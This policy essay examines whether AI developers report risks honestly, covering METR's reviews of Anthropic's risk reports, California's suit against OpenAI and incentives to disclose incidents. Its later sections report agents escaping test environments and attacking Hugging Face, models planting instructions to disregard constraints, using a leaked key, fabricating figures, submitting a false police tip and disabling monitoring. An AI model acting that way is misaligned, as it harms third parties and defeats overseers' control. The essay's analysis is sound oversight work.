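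In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that began to build the auditing profession the earlier bill needed. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that can test AI models, which the state must start certifying by January 2028, according to The Next Web. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. Neither that article nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions a duty on developers to hire an auditor.

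### Whether federal law will override it

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Congress had passed no statute pre-empting it as of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, but the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state law.

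Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of California's SB 53. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, called for a version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, SB 53's survival would depend on whether it was judged to be stronger.

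The bill would also preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could probably still sue a developer for deceiving the public. In the meantime, the uncertainty makes the fine a weaker deterrent. A developer that thinks SB 53 has a 70% chance of surviving until a court rules on its case should count a $1 million fine as $700,000, and as less after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers the lie.

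## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

A law against false statements works only if somebody can tell when a statement is false. The outsider best placed to do that for Anthropic's risk reports is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has reviewed all or part of four of these reports since October 2025. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it grew more critical of the evidence.

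| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed | Strong enough |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several weak subclaims |
| February 2026 Risk Report, automated research | Risk very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
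| August 2026 Risk Report, misalignment | Risk low | Agreed as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling misalignment out |
| August 2026 Risk Report, automated research | Risk low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold | METR could not publish most of the best evidence |

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Sabotage is harmful action that such a model takes on its own. The sections on automated research cover the risk that AI takes over research and development, including AI research.

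### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They wrote it as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later require. They considered nine ways a model could commit sabotage and argued that all were unlikely because the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide what they were doing on such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

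For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a critique of it by another Anthropic team. It also shared samples of test data and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's autonomy. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, though METR could not publish the answers. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

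Anthropic invited METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic planned to make to its report. METR found the cuts small and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the cut material, which affected how far the report's conclusions applied, and Anthropic added some detail.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems in the meantime.

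Correcting a report before publication improves it, but it can also let a developer exaggerate without penalty. Suppose a reviewer catches an exaggerated claim with probability $q$, and the developer then quietly corrects it. The claim survives with probability $1-q$, and the developer loses nothing if it is caught, so exaggerating is worth trying unless the reviewer catches everything. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reasoned this way, but a reader of the finished report couldn't have told if it had.

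For the next two reports, METR instead published one review of the version it first received and another of the revised version. It recommended that readers use the first review, so a flattering draft would stay on the record even after it was revised.

### Right for reasons outside the report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a companion review covers the 3 March version. METR again saw an unredacted copy. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company's alignment tests could reveal, since the model might have recognized that it was being tested. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, and was more confident in it because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

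METR reviewed only one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

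METR agreed with that report's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned changes in response. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipates those changes, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

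So Anthropic was probably right both times, but METR agreed with it partly for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. This limits what a run of agreements can prove about honesty. As in the formal models, the sender's honesty is tested only when the product is bad. If all these AI models really did pose little risk, Anthropic had no bad news on the main question to hide, and we can learn little from its record about how it would report on a dangerous model.

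### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), which contained some bad news, appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the 186-page report, lists three dangers that Anthropic assessed: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's two reviews deal with the first two.

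Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that it had an unreleased model and that a safeguard against weapons misuse had an eleven-month gap. Admissions like these are better evidence of honesty than a clean record, because a developer that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet about the gap.

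Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

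That last doubt is serious even if Anthropic is entirely sincere. If its methods would lead it to report "low" whether the risk was low or high, that rating is no more informative than one from a developer that calls every model safe.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but could do little to check its facts. The internal version did include examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these gave the reviewers a less favourable view of one of Anthropic's safeguards.

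Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none of these changes affected their conclusions. The terms were different again for the summary that METR (2026) had contributed on 1 September to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted that text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

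### Just under a factor of two

METR got far more access for the section on automated research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

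Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

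Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader who considered every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would take "less than two" to mean about 1.5.

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement seems to be about that factor of two.

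METR published its own measurements the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4.

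Those figures describe the speed-up from all causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. By a simple calculation, if the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. The values that wouldn't have surprised METR, 1.3 and 3, would become about 1.2 and 2.6. These estimates are for October, and the pace may have been slower in July. People with the same data could honestly disagree about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

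### When is a risk report false?

The miscount affected one survey answer. Anyone with access to the survey could confirm the error, and Anthropic could correct it. METR doesn't suggest that Anthropic made the error on purpose.

The argument about the threshold is over a disputed judgement, so showing that Anthropic's estimate was wrong wouldn't show that Anthropic had lied. Showing that would require comparing what it published with what it believed, as Griffin and Tang did for a rating agency. METR could make a similar comparison because it had both the public and private versions of the August report. The estimate was the same in both, but the public version left out how close it was to two and how plausible a higher figure seemed.

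That omission may have misled readers, and California's law covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones. But a prosecutor would have to show that the omitted doubt was material, and Anthropic could reply that it had published its honest best estimate.

Many of the statements in risk reports are too vague even for that argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. In the August report, for example, Anthropic supports its conclusion on misalignment with claims that one thing is "unlikely", another "somewhat unlikely" and a third "very unlikely". METR had also complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear in the pilot which tasks counted as complex.

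"Faster" is just as ambiguous. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A company could honestly report a factor of twelve or a factor of two, depending on what it meant by "faster".

Putting numbers on the risk would help reviewers, but events would still take a very long time to show who was right. Suppose a developer says that the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year when it is really 10%. Nine years out of ten would pass without a catastrophe anyway. For a quiet record of $n$ years to favour the developer's figure by 20 to 1, we would need

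$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^n \ge 20$$

which takes 32 years. Nobody can wait that long, so a reviewer has to look at the evidence behind the claim.

Cotra therefore thinks the most urgent task is to produce much more concrete evidence about the risk, rather than to verify companies' claims. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry could form their own opinions. It would also be easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

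### Evidence that only METR has seen

The November assessment fell well short of this ideal. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

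On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason for not publishing something doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

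He has a point. Ding modeled the same worry Anthropic has, that of speeding up its rivals, and also studied remedies like a confidential copy. If Anthropic refuses the second request too, it will need another reason, such as a fear of leaks.

METR has tried to make redactions less damaging by being open about them. Under the transparency approach it set out on 14 October, it may disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The November assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know roughly how much there is and which conclusions to trust less. Knowing how many private variants a developer tested on Chatbot Arena helps in much the same way.

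Redactions had been much less of a problem earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. The most likely reason for the difference is that evidence about how fast a company is improving its models, and why, is worth more to a competitor than most evidence about whether its agents misbehave.

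It may also have helped that the developers took part together. If three developers share something and the fourth refuses, the refusal is easy to notice. METR can also more easily risk annoying one developer when three others still give it access.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered within days that METR could not play that part. SE Gyges had three objections:

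- METR is too close to the industry. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.
- It has too few people.
- Any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members get equipment and office space from Anthropic. According to a Ukrainian news article (Sizov, 2026), they have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them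 as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic also gave up its veto. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are much better than those METR had agreed to earlier for the review of 20 October. How much more the public learns will depend on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories. Most of what it cut in November was commercially sensitive, and a broad reading of "architecture" could cover a lot.

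On independence, Anthropic replies that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That addresses the conflict of interest that rating agencies had, but not the influence of friendship. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, since a timid reviewer would be unlikely to have called two of Anthropic's reports inadequate. Gyges could answer that METR has still endorsed the overall conclusion every time. But an independent reviewer would also do that if the risk really was low, so METR's agreement doesn't settle whether it is independent.

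Six people represent more than twice the effort that went into the November assessment, but they are still very few for a company whose August report alone ran to 186 pages. Access doesn't guarantee good work, either. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, on the need for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Embedded reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that involved contacts with METR, may have made some people more careful.

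METR has never claimed as much authority as Amodei's comparison suggests. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited early versions of GPT-4 and Claude or meaningfully overseen their developers. Its work has grown considerably since then, but Gyges's third objection still stands, because a developer can dismiss METR and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

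### What a bad review costs

METR can't fine Anthropic, block a release or take away a customer. So far, the most visible consequence of its November findings is Byrne's correspondence.

Anthropic writes its own warning thresholds, though a threshold might have more force if crossing it obliged the company to act. The August report included an updated threshold for automated research, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the current framework, points out that the company can change the framework at any time. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, and Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility.

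Calvin also objects that Anthropic has written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. If California enforces that framework, Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy without breaking the rule on compliance. METR's finding that the models had plausibly crossed a threshold would then have little legal effect, though a false statement about the risk could still lead to a fine.

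METR is therefore not a platform in the model's sense. It raises the probability that a false report is detected, but others have to punish the sender. The sender, Anthropic, can also stop using METR as a reviewer.

This puts a ceiling on what a review can do. Let $L$ be what an unfavourable review would cost the developer, and $D$ what it would cost to be seen getting rid of the reviewer. If the developer can see the review coming and still prevent it, it will do so whenever

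$$L > D$$

so no review that it allows to appear will cost it more than $D$. When Anthropic held a veto, $D$ could have been close to zero, because the public might never have learned that a review existed. Now it would have to end an arrangement that it has announced to the world, which would look terrible. For the honesty of its reports, giving up the veto probably matters more than the laptops and office space.

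The ceiling would be higher if customers, insurers or regulators required a review by an evaluator that the developer couldn't choose or dismiss. Anthropic currently chooses its own evaluators. It and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't seem to commit Anthropic to using METR. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several more. Having more evaluators gives more chances to catch a mistake, but it also makes each one easier to replace. The rating agencies are an example of what can happen when the company under review can take its business elsewhere.

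## OpenAI's containment failure and the penalties that followed

An accident can disprove a safety claim that no reviewer has checked. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI says it found out days later from Hugging Face.

OpenAI publicly announced the attack on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attack fell outside the disclosure rules of SB 53, California's law against false statements about catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), so OpenAI had no legal duty to announce it. But Hugging Face already knew, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret.

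### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had then served OpenAI with a legal demand for information on 30 September. According to the state, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

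On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misled its customers and the public with several assurances.

| What OpenAI said, according to the complaint | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. |
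| It monitored its models robustly. | It learned of the attack from the victim, days later. |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage. | It carried on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models while training and experimenting. |

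California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

No court has ruled on any of this. Even if the state proves that the assurances were false, OpenAI may have believed them. "Ignored or missed" could describe a company that saw the warning signs and kept reassuring people, or one whose monitoring was too poor to reveal them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had evidence of the problem, which fits the first description better.

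Whatever OpenAI believed, the claim that a test environment is secure is much easier to disprove than most claims in a risk report. A single escape shows that the environment was not secure, whereas years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how large the risk was. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

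The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, and press accounts of the suit don't mention it as a ground. SB 53 would have fit the case poorly, because it covers only catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework. The Unfair Competition Law has neither limit and also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 in its case.

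Only the unfair-competition claim gives a developer a reason to be honest. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta, at the press conference, compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies may not test without proper safeguards. On that reasoning, a developer that had admitted its test environment might leak could still face a nuisance claim, and the admission would help prove that it had foreseen the danger.

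### What the state wants

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up the profits from it. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

SB 53 allows fines 400 times as large per violation, but the total in this case depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint names two OpenAI organisations as defendants. If the court found that each committed one violation for each of 80 losses of control, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would owe $2.5 billion each.

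The demand for profits could deter more than a fixed fine, since it grows with the gain from the lie. If a developer gains $G$ from a lie and, with probability $q$, has to hand over that gain and pay a fine $F$, the lie doesn't pay when

$$q(G+F) \ge G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F \ge \frac{1-q}{q}\,G$$

Taking back the developer's profits would lower the minimum fine for a lie worth $70 million from $140 million to $70 million at $q = 0.5$, but only from $700 million to $630 million at $q = 0.1$, so it helps little when detection is unlikely. A court would also have to decide which profits came from the misleading assurances. OpenAI didn't sell its test environment, but it did sell models that it had developed with the help of such tests.

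OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint about being singled out has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. OpenAI had also kept its place in the market by then, having released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after announcing the attack.

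### Incidents that the developers reported themselves

On 16 September, two weeks before the subpoena, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models fail to follow human values and safety goals. It wrote that decisions about the future of AI should rest on evidence that outsiders can check. It also disclosed six new incidents, all involving unreleased research models or training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes several of them:

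- During training, one model added unauthorised instructions to summaries of its own work, some of them telling it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, added instructions during its training to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model that was answering questions about company earnings found a leaked access key online and used it. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up.
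- Some models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it.

Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding most of these incidents, so the September reports are better evidence of candour than the July announcement. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and readers who don't know how many incidents there were face the same problem as readers of a Chatbot Arena score who don't know how many variants the developer tested.

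The figure of more than 80 losses of control became public only with the state's lawsuit. The six incidents OpenAI had published may not all be among those 80, because a model inventing earnings figures may not count as a loss of control. But a developer that writes its own reporting framework can publish its milder failures and withhold worse ones. It could reduce suspicion of this by publishing the total number of incidents at each level of severity.

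On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

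In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

The police had a legitimate complaint, but their reaction also shows why a developer might not report an incident it discovers late. Reporting the incident reveals how long the developer took to notice it. The longer the delay, the more embarrassing the report and the stronger the temptation to say nothing. A rule that counted the delay from the day of discovery would reduce that temptation, but it would also excuse developers that don't look very hard.

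### Did candour bring the penalties?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

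Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Reuters (December 2026), summarizing Bloomberg's report, notes that both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach.

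On 12 November several nonprofits also sued five AI developers under California's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack and four other incidents, including the false police tip. All five incidents involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Google, Meta and SpaceX are also defendants.

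OpenAI and Anthropic might have faced trouble even if they had stayed silent. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, before the September and October reports. Meta also disclosed a breakout, yet the Commission's reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two have some of the most capable models, so they may have had more serious incidents and attracted more attention. A developer that stays silent can also get into trouble when the people it harms come forward. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including from dangerous medical advice.

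But a candid report gives opponents material to use against the developer. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research paper, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Even OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, help the state argue that the July attack was foreseeable.

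A company lawyer who read that complaint might well advise researchers to publish less. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding too much, so the lawsuit could make developers more open if courts punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that a developer discovers an incident nobody else knows about. If it reports the incident, its penalty is $R$, which includes fines, legal costs and lost customers. If it stays silent, others find out with probability $q$ and the penalty is then $P$. A developer that cares only about these costs reports the incident when

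$$R \le qP$$

If the penalty is the same whether the developer reports an incident or someone else discovers it, so that $R = P$, the developer reports only if discovery is certain. With a penalty of $100 million and a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $10 million on average and a report costs $100 million. To remove this $90 million disincentive to report, the authorities would have to cut the penalty for a reported incident to $10 million or less.

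The discount for reporting an incident doesn't have to weaken deterrence. A developer that planned to stay silent already expected to pay $10 million on average for each incident. With the discount, it reports the incident and pays $10 million for certain. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this point about law enforcement in general in 1994.

Some developers might have reported even at the full penalty, out of conscience or because a victim already knew. The discount cuts their penalty from $100 million to $10 million, so they have less reason to prevent incidents.

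It also has a drawback when some incidents are easier to discover than others and the authorities offer the same discount for all of them. Suppose half of all incidents have an outside victim and a 0.5 probability of being discovered by others. The other half stay inside the company and have a 0.05 probability of being discovered. The penalty for a concealed incident is still $100 million.

| Penalty for a reported incident | What the developer reports | Average expected penalty per incident |
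|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Nothing | $27.5 million |
| $50 million | Incidents with an outside victim | $27.5 million |
| $5 million | Everything | $5 million |

A 50% discount doesn't weaken deterrence, but it leaves the internal incidents hidden. A 95% discount reveals every incident but cuts the average expected penalty by 82%. A developer that could prevent a typical incident by spending $20 million on better containment would do so under the 50% discount but not under the 95% discount.

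The authorities could avoid much of this loss by giving the larger discount only for incidents that outsiders were unlikely to discover. The discount would then be small for the July attack, which Hugging Face already knew about, and large for the summaries with hidden instructions. But the developer knows better than the authorities how likely discovery was, and would always describe it as unlikely.

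Raising the penalty for concealment works better in the example. If that penalty rose to $1 billion, the developer would report everything even if each report cost it $50 million, and deterrence would be stronger than before. But the authorities can punish concealment as a separate offence only if the developer had a duty to report and they can prove it knew about the incident.

A heavy penalty for concealment might lead developers to monitor their agents less closely, because they can't conceal what they haven't noticed. One remedy, suggested by Bonta's allegation that OpenAI failed to monitor its tests properly, is to punish poor monitoring as well.

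California also controls only part of $R$. It could forgive its own fine, but it can't stop the FTC, the European Commission or a nonprofit's lawyers from acting on the same public report. If their actions would cost the developer $30 million, $R$ would still be $30 million even if California promised complete leniency. In the example with a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would still stay silent. A confidential report would avoid some of these costs, but the public would learn less from it.

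### What a developer gains from confessing

A report can bring benefits as well as penalties. If the benefits are worth $B$, the developer reports when $R - B \le qP$. The Next Web quotes a cynical reading by Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who pointed out that OpenAI gets to say its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

A developer that reported incidents to advertise its models' abilities would favour the impressive ones. An attack on another AI company demonstrates what a model can do, but invented earnings figures only make it look unreliable. OpenAI published both kinds of failure, which is some evidence that advertising wasn't its motive. Regulators may also be more lenient with a developer that confesses early, but there is little sign so far that they have been with OpenAI.

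Hugging Face's chief executive called for a general duty to report incidents on 3 August, and on 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. If all developers had to report their incidents, a candid developer would no longer stand out as the one with the problem, and the penalty for concealment would have a legal basis.

How much such a duty revealed would depend on how it defined an incident. OpenAI proposed that the duty cover conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would count. The false police tip probably wouldn't, because Claude submitted it through a public website. A model's instructions to hide mistakes probably wouldn't count either. Developers would therefore still decide for themselves whether to report most of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September.

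### Employees who might speak

For an incident inside the company, $q$ depends heavily on the staff. On 9 October, the day of Anthropic's account, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

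The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information and an employee can break those restrictions while trying to inform an outside evaluator. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what permission they had and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct before.

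The dismissals' effect on detection doesn't depend on who is right about them, because other employees will act on what they believe happened. If ten people could each report a hidden incident and each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 18%, as with false statements under SB 53. If the dismissals frighten them and each person's chance falls to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to just under 10%.

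With a $100 million penalty for concealment, and no other way for outsiders to find out, the developer would itself have reported the incident if doing so cost up to $18 million. Now it would do so only if reporting cost less than $10 million. Employees' fear therefore makes the developer less likely to report the incident, as well as less likely to be caught hiding it.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but METR is neither. A developer could decide in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator, as Anthropic has partly done for METR's team. The rules would have to be clear enough for employees to know before a conversation whether it could get them fired.
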